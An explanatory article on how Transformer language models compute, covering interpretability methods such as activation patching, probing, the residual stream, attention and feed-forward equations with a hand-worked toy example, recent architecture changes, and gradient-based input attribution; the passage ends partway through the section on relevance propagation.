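# The inner workings of Transformer language models: locating what causes a prediction and decoding what is represented

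## What does it mean to explain a language model from the inside?

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot writes its answers by picking a piece, adding it to the passage and computing again. Almost all current language models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Engineers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Training encodes those rules in millions or billions of unlabeled numbers.

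Interpretability is the attempt to recover how a language model computes its answers. Much testing of language models only scores the answers themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that two models with identical answers can compute them in quite different ways, one through features that generalise and the other through brittle shortcuts. We cannot distinguish these models by their scores alone. Explaining a model from the inside means looking at the numbers it computes between input and output, and often changing them to see what effect this has.

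### From text to numbers and back

Before a model processes text, a fixed procedure cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. Each token in the vocabulary has a vector, an ordered list of *d* numbers, stored as a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. For the token "France", the model looks up the row for "France". One can picture a vector as an arrow in a space of *d* dimensions, which is why researchers speak of directions inside a model.

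The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, feed-forward blocks transform the vector at a single position, and each adds its result to the running vector there. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by another matrix, the unembedding, and obtains one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

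$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "the", with logits 5, 3 and 2. Softmax would give them probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The difference of 2 between "Paris" and "Lyon" makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable.

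Probabilities for the next token are enough to score a text of any length, thanks to the chain rule of probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use it to split the probability of a whole text into one factor per token:

$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $t_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_i$ is everything before it, which is empty for the first token. If each word is one token, the probability of "The capital of France is Paris" is the probability of "The", times that of "capital" after "The", and so on up to "Paris" after the five tokens before it. Training adjusts the model so that this product is high on a large body of text. The objective contains nothing about countries or capitals. Most work on explaining models concerns a single factor in the product, the prediction of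 one next token.

A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is still a standard test case, uses the same 117 million weights for a prompt about France as for a prompt about Japan. Activations, also called representations, are the vectors that the model computes anew for each prompt. Asking where the model stores a fact is a question about weights, while asking what information a vector contained just before the answer is a question about activations.

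One more tool comes up constantly. A gradient measures how sensitive an output is to a small change in each of the numbers it depends on. If $f(x)$ is the logit of "Paris" and $x$ the vector for "France", then for a small change $\delta$

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ has one entry per coordinate of $x$. An entry of 2 means that raising that coordinate by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.02. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to decide how to adjust them. Interpretability research mostly keeps the weights fixed and takes gradients with respect to the input or the activations. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes. A token's probability $p$ changes with its own logit at the rate $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.999. A nearly certain prediction therefore looks insensitive to any small change, even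 though deleting "France" from the prompt would make it much less likely.

### Two questions about one prompt

Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Locating means finding which of the five words, and which heads, feed-forward blocks or neurons (single values inside a feed-forward block), led the model to that answer. Decoding means taking the vector at the position of "is" partway through the computation and working out what it represents. The vector might already encode Paris, or only France, or only that the sentence calls for a capital.

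Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, did both with nearly this prompt, mainly in GPT-2 small. They made 225 prompts by filling 15 sentence templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", with 15 countries. To locate what caused the prediction, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average over the prompts, which removes information specific to the country, and measured how far the logit of the right capital fell. Of the model's 144 heads, head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 (counting from zero) contributed most. To decode what was represented, they applied the unembedding to the vector at the last position after each layer, as though the model ended there. On average, the country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

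The results fit together well, but each alone would have explained little. The replacement experiment identifies two heads as important but doesn't show what they do. Further decoding showed that they do different things. Head 8 of layer 9 can to some extent turn countries into capitals by itself. When Lv and colleagues gave it only the raw embedding of a country, its output still pointed to some of the right capitals. Head 0 of layer 10 can't do this, but it is active on a variety of tasks and seems to amplify whichever answer is already strongest in the running vector. The layer-by-layer readout, by contrast, shows "France" giving way to "Paris" but doesn't show which component made the change.

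Another reason to ask what an important component carries is that different heads can raise the same answer based on different information. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts such as "[athlete] plays the sport of" and found that some heads respond to the subject and supply its attributes, including ones the prompt did not ask about, while others respond to the relation and supply many answers of the right kind. In the capital prompt, one head might similarly raise "Paris" because Paris is in France and another because Paris is a capital, like Rome and Tokyo. Both heads would score as important, but their scores would not show this difference.

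### Present is not the same as used

A representation can also contain information that doesn't affect the output. A classifier, called a probe, might well recover from the vector at "France" that the country is in Europe or that its name has six letters, though the answer "Paris" may depend on neither. The probe shows that a pattern in the vectors correlates with a property of the text across many inputs. The property may be left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, or the probe may have detected something else that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

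To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it. In the usual method, called activation patching, they keep the prompt, overwrite one activation, let the rest of the model run and compare the new output with the original. Ferrando and colleagues borrow notation from causal inference to write the two outputs as $f(x)$ and $f(x \mid \mathrm{do}(f^c(x)=\tilde h))$, where $f^c(x)$ is what component $c$ computed and $\tilde h$ is the value that replaces it. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because researchers can read and overwrite every number in them, which is impossible in a brain.

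In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) show that probes can read information from a model's vectors even when the model doesn't rely on it for its predictions. They trained very small Transformers on strings of nested brackets, where closing a bracket correctly requires finding the most recent one still open. In the string ([{}]) the number of open brackets runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and probes could read this depth from the models' vectors. Yet on the harder versions of the task, erasing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on pairs of brackets that were far apart. Cutting only the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered that accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while cutting a random link lowered it by 0.014.

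These models have two layers with one head each, and their task depends on fetching one token, which favours a sharp result. Calling depth "unused" would also be too strong. Sharma and colleagues intervened on the quantities that determine where the attention head attends, and found that the depth and distance directions play a part in this. In general, unchanged behaviour after erasing information is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it, as Barez and colleagues warn, because a copy elsewhere or another route through the network can preserve the output.

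Vectors can also affect a prediction when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined Transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors for the objects changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little about the count from those vectors. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but patching no longer affected the prediction. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) had a model play both speakers in planning conversations and looked for its estimate of the partner's expertise. That estimate was readable in early layers, but intervening on it changed the output only past the network's midpoint. An attribute stated outright in the text did not show the same delay.

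Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe can identify the features that drive a model's behaviour without an intervention. They took a probe that separates true from false statements, broke its direction down into smaller learned features, ranked these by how closely they lined up with the probe, and removed them from the model. The features closest to the probe were not reliably the ones that drove behaviour. Adding statistics on how the features activate improved the selection considerably, but the removal experiment was still needed to distinguish features that drove behaviour from those that only carried readable information.

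### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can also be convincing but wrong about how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. One of its examples is a system with an added component trained on human-written explanations to justify each decision. The justifications will tend to sound right because they imitate human ones, but they need not reflect how the system made the decision. Similarly, if a chatbot explains its answer "Paris" by mentioning the seat of the French government, the explanation is true but doesn't describe what head 8 of layer 9 did.

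Researchers who study the internals can also be misled by a plausible explanation. The account in which a country's name arrives at one layer and its capital replaces it at the next is attractive partly because a programmer would write a lookup that way. It is credible only to the extent that it predicts the results of interventions. If a head supplies the country, replacing its output with the one it had on a prompt about Japan should push the answer towards Tokyo. Barez and colleagues complain that the field still tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones. Among the measures they propose is the correlation between the importance a method assigns to components and the change in output when someone intervenes on them, so on their view faithfulness is a matter of degree.

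### How surveys divide the methods

The division into locating and decoding comes from the 2024 primer. Ferrando and colleagues sort methods by whether they localise the inputs and components behind a prediction or decode the information in representations, and they argue that fully understanding a prediction requires both. Other surveys divide the field differently. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into localising and steering, and counts probes and readouts in vocabulary terms as localising. This is partly reasonable, because running a probe on each layer in turn shows where a property becomes readable. But it groups the place where information can be found with the place where the model uses it, and the bracket experiments show how much these can differ.

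Barez and colleagues arrange methods along a spectrum from correlational to causal evidence. Behavioural tests establish what a model does, probes and scores for input words indicate where relevant information lies, and mechanistic analysis shows how the computation produces the behaviour. They reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that examines the model's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. Even an accurate probe does not meet that standard by itself. Their classification is better than the primer's for judging the strength of a claim, but less helpful for seeing what a method is meant to find out. They concede that mechanistic analysis is resource-intensive and often incomplete, and they recommend generating hypotheses for it with probes, which require fewer resources.

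Some methods combine locating causes with decoding representations. Patchscopes, which the primer covers, decodes a vector by patching it from one prompt into a second prompt worded to elicit a description of the vector's content. Probes, which are decoding tools, can also be used to intervene, because a trained probe yields a direction in the vector space that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment in which subtracting the direction for positive sentiment from the running vector was enough to make the model write text of the opposite sentiment.

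## What does a Transformer compute, step by step?

The first Transformer was a translation system, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. GPT-2 and most language models since keep only the decoder, in which each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A forward pass is one run of such a decoder-only model.

The equations below use row vectors, so a matrix multiplies a vector from the right, as in $xW$. Papers that use column vectors write the same products in reverse order.

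### The residual stream

The forward pass begins with one embedding per token. GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention scores would otherwise not depend on where a token stands. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every layer then makes two additions to it, one from its attention block and one from its feed-forward block:

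$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Each block only adds to the vector, so after the last layer it equals the embedding plus everything the blocks have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but a vector that one layer writes to it stays available to every later layer until some component writes its negative. They found hints that some components do this. Some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract what they detect.

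Feed-forward neurons all write to the same stream, and they far outnumber its dimensions. Each feed-forward block typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream, so the first half of a 50-layer model has 100 neurons per dimension. Attention heads can overlap less, because each one usually works with only 64 or 128 dimensions at a time, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

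Leaving normalisation aside, we could rotate every vector in the stream, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get exactly the same output. We therefore have no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself, so researchers look for information in directions instead.

### Normalisation

Before each block, modern models rescale a copy of the stream's vector, which keeps training stable. The stream itself stays as it was. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and many later models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square:

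$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k z_k^2}}\odot\gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. With $\gamma$ set to ones, RMSNorm turns $(4,3)$ into about $(1.13, 0.85)$, which has the same direction and a length of $\sqrt{2}$. LayerNorm first removes the vector's component along $(1,1,\dots,1)$ and then rescales the rest to length $\sqrt{d}$.

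If we treat $\sigma$ as a fixed number, normalisation does little to complicate the picture of a simple sum. Everything else in LayerNorm is a linear map plus a constant, which we can fold into the weights of the next block, so Elhage and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations. But $\sigma$ changes with the input. When the rest of the stream has a large norm, LayerNorm divides by a larger number, and the same vector from the same head moves the logits less.

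### Attention: where to read and what to move

At position $i$, an attention head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. It computes a query $x_iW_Q$ from the current position and a key $x_jW_K$ from each position $j$, both with $d_h$ numbers, and takes the dot product of the two. After division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, a softmax over the positions makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1:

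$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_iW_Q\,(x_jW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

The second form holds because transposing a product reverses its order, so $(x_jW_K)^\top = W_K^\top x_j^\top$. This puts $W_Q$ next to $W_K^\top$, and their product is the $d \times d$ matrix $W_{QK}$.

The head then computes a value $x_jW_V$ for each position, averages the values with these weights, and multiplies the average by $W_O$ to return to the $d$ dimensions of the stream:

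$$\mathrm{head}_i = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O = \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$$

There is no non-linear operation between $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are just numbers, so these two matrices can also be merged into one. Programmers often stack the results of all heads and multiply them by one large output matrix. This is equivalent to computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs, but the separate form is more useful for studying a single head.

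Merging the matrices would make a model inefficient to run. With $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_h = 64$, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together contain 131,072 numbers, while their product contains 1,048,576. The product is still better for interpretation, because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling $W_V$ and halving $W_O$ would leave every output of the head unchanged, since the output depends only on their product.

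The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines how the head transforms the vectors at those positions. In "The capital of France is", the query-key matrix of some head might give "France" a high weight from the position of "is". Its output-value matrix might then map the direction for France to the direction for Paris. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. A head with the same output-value matrix and a different query-key matrix would still map France to Paris, but in different contexts. The attention weights depend on all the positions together, because the softmax normalizes them to sum to 1. Once the weights are fixed, each earlier token contributes a linear function of its own vector.

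### The feed-forward block as a memory

After attention, the feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. The simplest common choice for $g$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. We can write the result as a sum over neurons:

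$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\text{in}})W_{\text{out}} = \sum_u g(x\cdot k_u)\,v_u$$

Here $k_u$ is column $u$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_u$ is row $u$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, read this sum as a lookup. The key $k_u$ measures how well the current vector matches some pattern, and the neuron adds its value $v_u$ to the stream in proportion to the match. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) notes that the inventors of the Transformer had already made this comparison in 2017. An attention head also matches against keys and adds up values, but it computes them from each prompt, while those of a feed-forward block are fixed weights. The feed-forward block also has no softmax, so its coefficients need not add up to 1.

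To find out what such memories contain, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons from each layer. For each of the 160 keys, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns among these beginnings and found at least one for every key. A key in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows. Keys in the first nine layers mostly responded to surface patterns like a shared last word, while keys in later layers more often responded to a topic.

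This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because a pattern needed only three similar texts out of 25, one person judged each key, and the average key had 3.6 patterns. The students also saw only the texts on which a neuron was most active, so their judgments reveal little about what it does when moderately active.

The values are harder to interpret than the keys. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by the unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They checked whether the highest-scoring token was the actual next token in the text that most activated the corresponding key. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened, and in the later layers the rate rose to at most 3.5%. Random guessing would be right 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are connected, but this test shows the connection for only a small minority of neurons. The values in lower layers may well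 contain information that the unembedding can't decode.

A single neuron rarely determines the block's output. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any of its neurons. If facts are spread over the values of many neurons in this way, it is harder to change a fact by rewriting the weights.

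We still have a reason to expect single neurons to carry more meaning than single coordinates of the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues explain why by considering a block without the non-linear function, $xW_{\text{in}}W_{\text{out}}$. We could insert a rotation $O$ and its inverse between the two matrices, which would change the neurons' values but not the output, so the individual neurons would be arbitrary. A non-linear function that acts on each coordinate separately, such as ReLU, prevents this. ReLU turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt{2},0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The choice of axes therefore affects the result, so training may line up useful patterns with them.

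That makes meaningful neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Still, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these memories are nearly as interpretable as the units that researchers train separate networks to find.

### A forward pass by hand

The last step applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one column per vocabulary token. Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector with that token's column. Without any layers between the embedding and the unembedding, the logits would depend only on the current token, so the model could at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Information from earlier tokens can reach the prediction only through the attention heads.

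We can follow the whole computation in a toy model with a two-dimensional stream. It has one layer with one head and one ReLU neuron, and the next token can be "Paris", "Rome" or "the". The prompt has two tokens, say "France" and "is", with embeddings $x_1 = (0,1)$ and $x_2 = (1,0)$. The model has no normalisation, because in two dimensions LayerNorm would turn every vector with unequal coordinates into $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ and destroy almost all the information.

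Let $d_h = 1$ and let the head have the merged matrices

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \ln 3\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

The last position's score for the earlier token is $x_2W_{QK}x_1^\top = \ln 3$, and its score for itself is 0. Since $e^{\ln 3} = 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The output-value matrix turns $(0,1)$ into $(0,4)$ and $(1,0)$ into $(0,0)$, so the head adds $0.75\cdot(0,4) + 0.25\cdot(0,0) = (0,3)$.

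The stream at the last position is now $(1,3)$. The neuron's key is $(0,1)$, so its activation is 3. Its value is $(1,0)$, so it adds $(3,0)$ to the stream. The unembedding columns are $(1,1)$ for "Paris", $(1,0)$ for "Rome" and $(0,1)$ for "the". The table shows the result of applying them after each addition.

| After adding | Residual stream | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
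| the head's output | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| the neuron's output | (4, 3) | 7 | 4 | 3 |

Softmax turns the final logits of 7, 4 and 3 into probabilities of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The head raises the logits of "Paris" and "the" equally, and the neuron raises those of "Paris" and "Rome" equally. "Paris" has the highest logit because it is the only token that both raise. Every logit is a sum of such contributions, and methods that divide a prediction among components start from this fact. But the contributions are not independent. Without the head, the neuron's activation would be 0, and "Paris" and "Rome" would each have a probability of 0.42.

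The toy model also shows how close a Transformer is to a linear function once we fix the attention weights and which neurons are active. Its final vector $(4,3)$ then splits into $(3,3)$ from the earlier token and $(1,0)$ from the last one. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) did the same with real models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. He froze the normalisation scales, the attention weights and the non-linear part of the feed-forward blocks at the values they took for one prompt. One matrix per input token then reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ at 32-bit precision.

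These matrices are valid only for the prompt they came from, so changing one word means computing new ones. They also don't show why the attention weights took the values they did, which is often the more interesting question.

### What current open models change

Apart from bias terms, GPT-2 follows these equations closely. Open models of 2025 and 2026 modify nearly all of them, largely so that processing long texts takes less compute and memory. Many methods for studying models were developed on the older design, so it matters which equations still hold.

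**Rotary positions.** Many models no longer add a position vector to the embedding. They rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, one pair of coordinates at a time. In the dot product only the difference between the two angles remains, so the score before scaling becomes

$$x_i\,W_Q\,R_{i-j}\,W_K^\top\,x_j^\top$$

where $R_{i-j}$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. Suppose a query and a key have length 1 and point the same way, and each position adds 10 degrees. Their score is 0.98 at a distance of one token and 0 at a distance of nine. The attention equation survives, but with a different query-key matrix for every distance. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, applies the rotation to only 64 dimensions of each query and key. The full-attention layers of Kimi K3, which Moonshot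 AI released in July 2026, have no positional encoding at all, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, so one query-key matrix again serves all distances.

**Shared keys and values.** To generate text, a model has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Llama 3 saves space by using the same keys and values for several heads. Both equations still hold. Each head has its own $W_Q$ and $W_O$, and therefore its own merged matrices, but the merged matrices of heads in the same group have a factor in common.

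DeepSeek-V4 goes much further, using a single vector as both key and value for all heads and compressing the vectors of many neighbouring tokens into one. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that the smaller version, V4-Flash, has 20 layers that read entries compressed 128 to 1 and 21 that select the 512 highest-scoring entries. Both kinds of layer also read a window of recent, uncompressed tokens. A head's output is still a weighted sum, but most of its terms now represent blocks of text, so a high attention weight doesn't identify a token unless one also works out how much each token contributed to its block.

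*DeepSeek-V4* makes two smaller changes that affect the attention weights. The model normalises queries and keys just before the dot product, so the merged query-key matrix gives the scores only up to a factor that varies with the input. It also adds a learned term to the denominator of the softmax, so the weights can sum to less than 1 and a head can add almost nothing when the prompt contains nothing relevant to it. If that term were 1 in the toy model, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.2, and the head would add $(0,2.4)$ instead of $(0,3)$.

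**Gates.** In Llama 3 and many later models, each neuron has two sets of input weights. The block multiplies the two dot products, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of ReLU called Swish:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u \mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot k_u)\,(x\cdot k'_u)\,v_u$$

The output of a gated MLP is still a sum over values, and single neurons are still good candidates for carrying meaning because the multiplication also acts on each coordinate separately. But each neuron's key is now a pair of vectors, and its coefficient can be strongly negative. The neuron can therefore push the residual stream either towards its value or away from it, and a list of the texts with its highest activations shows only one of these effects.

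Some attention layers have gates too. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5 multiply each coordinate of a head's result by a gate. The gate sits between $W_V$ and $W_O$ and depends on the current token, so the two matrices merge into a different matrix, $W_V\,\mathrm{diag}(\text{gate}_i)\,W_O$, at each position $i$ instead of a single fixed one.

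**Mixtures of experts.** A mixture of experts replaces one large feed-forward block with many small ones, the experts. A router computes a score for each expert from the current vector, runs the few with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs with weights $r_e$:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{chosen}} r_e(x)\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x)$$

According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the most common design for large models of this type includes this kind of routing, with many fine-grained experts. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses 8 of them at a time. Kimi K3 has 896 and uses 16 (Kimi, 2026). It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them to process a token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

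The key-value sum still holds within each chosen expert, with an extra factor from the router. But an explanation must also cover the router, because a neuron in an unchosen expert contributes nothing, however well its key matches. DeepSeek-V4 avoids this complication in its first few layers, where a fixed rule chooses the experts from the token's identity alone.

**Linear attention.** Some layers drop the softmax, which is where SemiAnalysis (2026) starts its account of Kimi K3's attention. In the simplest version, with query $q_i$, keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, the result is

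$$\sum_{j\le i}(q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j = q_i\,S_i, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + k_i^\top v_i$$

The model keeps one matrix $S$ of fixed size and updates it with each token, so it no longer has to store every earlier key and value. The layers in current models refine the update so that a new value can replace the old one stored under a similar key and old content can fade. The output is still a weighted sum of values, and the output-value matrix keeps its role, but the softmax equation no longer gives the weights. They can be negative and need not sum to 1, and with the refined update, an early token's weight also depends on the keys that came after it. In Kimi K3, a convolution also mixes neighbouring tokens into the values first.

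No major design uses only linear attention layers. Qwen3.5 has three for every layer with ordinary softmax attention. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports 69 linear and 24 full-attention layers in Kimi K3. Analyzing only softmax attention patterns would therefore miss about three quarters of the attention layers in either model.

**Several residual streams.** DeepSeek-V4 also changes the residual stream itself, through what its developers call hyper-connections. Each position has several streams, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. A block $F$ reads a mix of them and writes back to all of them:

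$$X^{\text{new}} = BX + C\,F(AX)$$

The row $A$ mixes the streams into one ordinary vector for the block, the column $C$ distributes the block's output over the streams, and the square matrix $B$ mixes the streams with each other. The model computes all three partly from $X$, so they vary with the input. With a single stream and $A = B = C = 1$, this is the usual addition of the block's output to the stream.

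The developers found that training often became unstable when $B$ could be any matrix, so they require its entries to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. With two streams, for example, $B$ might keep three quarters of each and add the remaining quarter to the other, turning $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$ into $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$.

$B$ mixes whole vectors without mixing their coordinates, so what a head writes keeps its direction, and only the amount in each stream changes. Because the constraint makes each column of $B$ sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the total of all the streams, which stays at $(4,4)$ in the example. The total therefore still grows by simple addition, with each block's output scaled by the sum of the entries of $C$. However, the blocks receive the mix $AX$, not the total, so a vector that is prominent in the total may hardly reach a given block. The 40-layer successor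 from September, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), retains a version of these connections.

Kimi K3 departs further from the single stream. With its Attention Residuals, each layer computes a weight for each of the earlier representations it can draw on, much as a head does for tokens, and receives their weighted sum instead of the plain sum of all earlier outputs. Each layer's input is still a sum of earlier contributions, so in principle we can still divide it among components. But later layers no longer all share one running total. What layer 10 writes might reach layer 20 at full strength and layer 30 hardly at all, so anyone asking what the model represents "at layer 20" has to specify which later layer's input they mean.

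## Which input tokens does a prediction depend on?

Input attribution gives each token in the prompt a score for its contribution to one prediction. Training-data attribution is the separate task of finding the training examples behind a prediction. In the prompt "The capital of France is", we expect "France" to get a high score for the prediction "Paris". But researchers define "contribution" in several ways, and these definitions give different scores even on a model small enough to compute by hand.

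The toy model from the previous section is a convenient test case. Its prompt was "France is", with embeddings $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and its logit for "Paris" was 7.

### Gradients

The cheapest methods differentiate the logit $f_w$ of the predicted token $w$ with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of each input token. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for the whole prompt. Each gradient has $d$ entries, so researchers reduce it to one number per token, by taking either its length or its dot product with the embedding:

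$$A_i^{\text{norm}} = \|\nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)\|, \qquad A_i^{\text{grad}\times\text{input}} = \nabla_{x_i} f_w(x)\cdot x_i$$

The gradient's length measures how sensitive the logit is to small changes in the embedding. Gradient times input extends a practice from linear models, where people multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. For $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at the point $(2,1)$, the products are 6 and −2, which add up to the output of 4.

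In a Transformer, the scores need not add up to the output. In the toy model, gradient times input gives 7.65 for "France" and 2.65 for "is". These sum to 10.30, but the logit is 7, because the attention weight depends on both embeddings and gradient times input assigns the full effect to each.

Gradients can also miss an input's effect where the function is flat. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit, even though setting it to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, the gradient of a token's probability is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1. Differentiating the logit instead avoids the flat region of the softmax, but neurons inside the network can still be in flat regions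 of their activation functions.

### Integrated gradients

To get around flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. The method compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that stands for missing information, such as a zero vector for every token. It averages the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and multiplies by the distance:

$$A_i^{\text{IG}} = (x_i - x_i')\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f_w\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

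In the example with baseline 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its integral is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true change in the output.

The scores from integrated gradients always add up to $f_w(x) - f_w(x')$, a property called completeness. In the toy model with a zero baseline, "France" gets 5.35 and "is" gets 1.65, a total of 7. In practice one approximates the integral with a sum, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations according to Sundararajan and colleagues.

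The drawback is that the scores depend on the baseline. A black image is a fairly natural way to represent the absence of content, but a zero vector is not the embedding of any word. The points between it and the embedding of "France" don't correspond to words either, so the method averages gradients at inputs the model never receives.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backwards. It treats the logit as a quantity of relevance and divides it among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until it reaches the input. In the simplest version, each unit gets a share proportional to what it contributed:

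$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{z_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'k}}\,R_k, \qquad \sum_i R_i = \sum_k R_k$$

Here $z_{ik}$ is the amount unit $i$ added to the sum at unit $k$. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those units get relevance 4 and 2. The second equation is the conservation rule, which keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer. LRP takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

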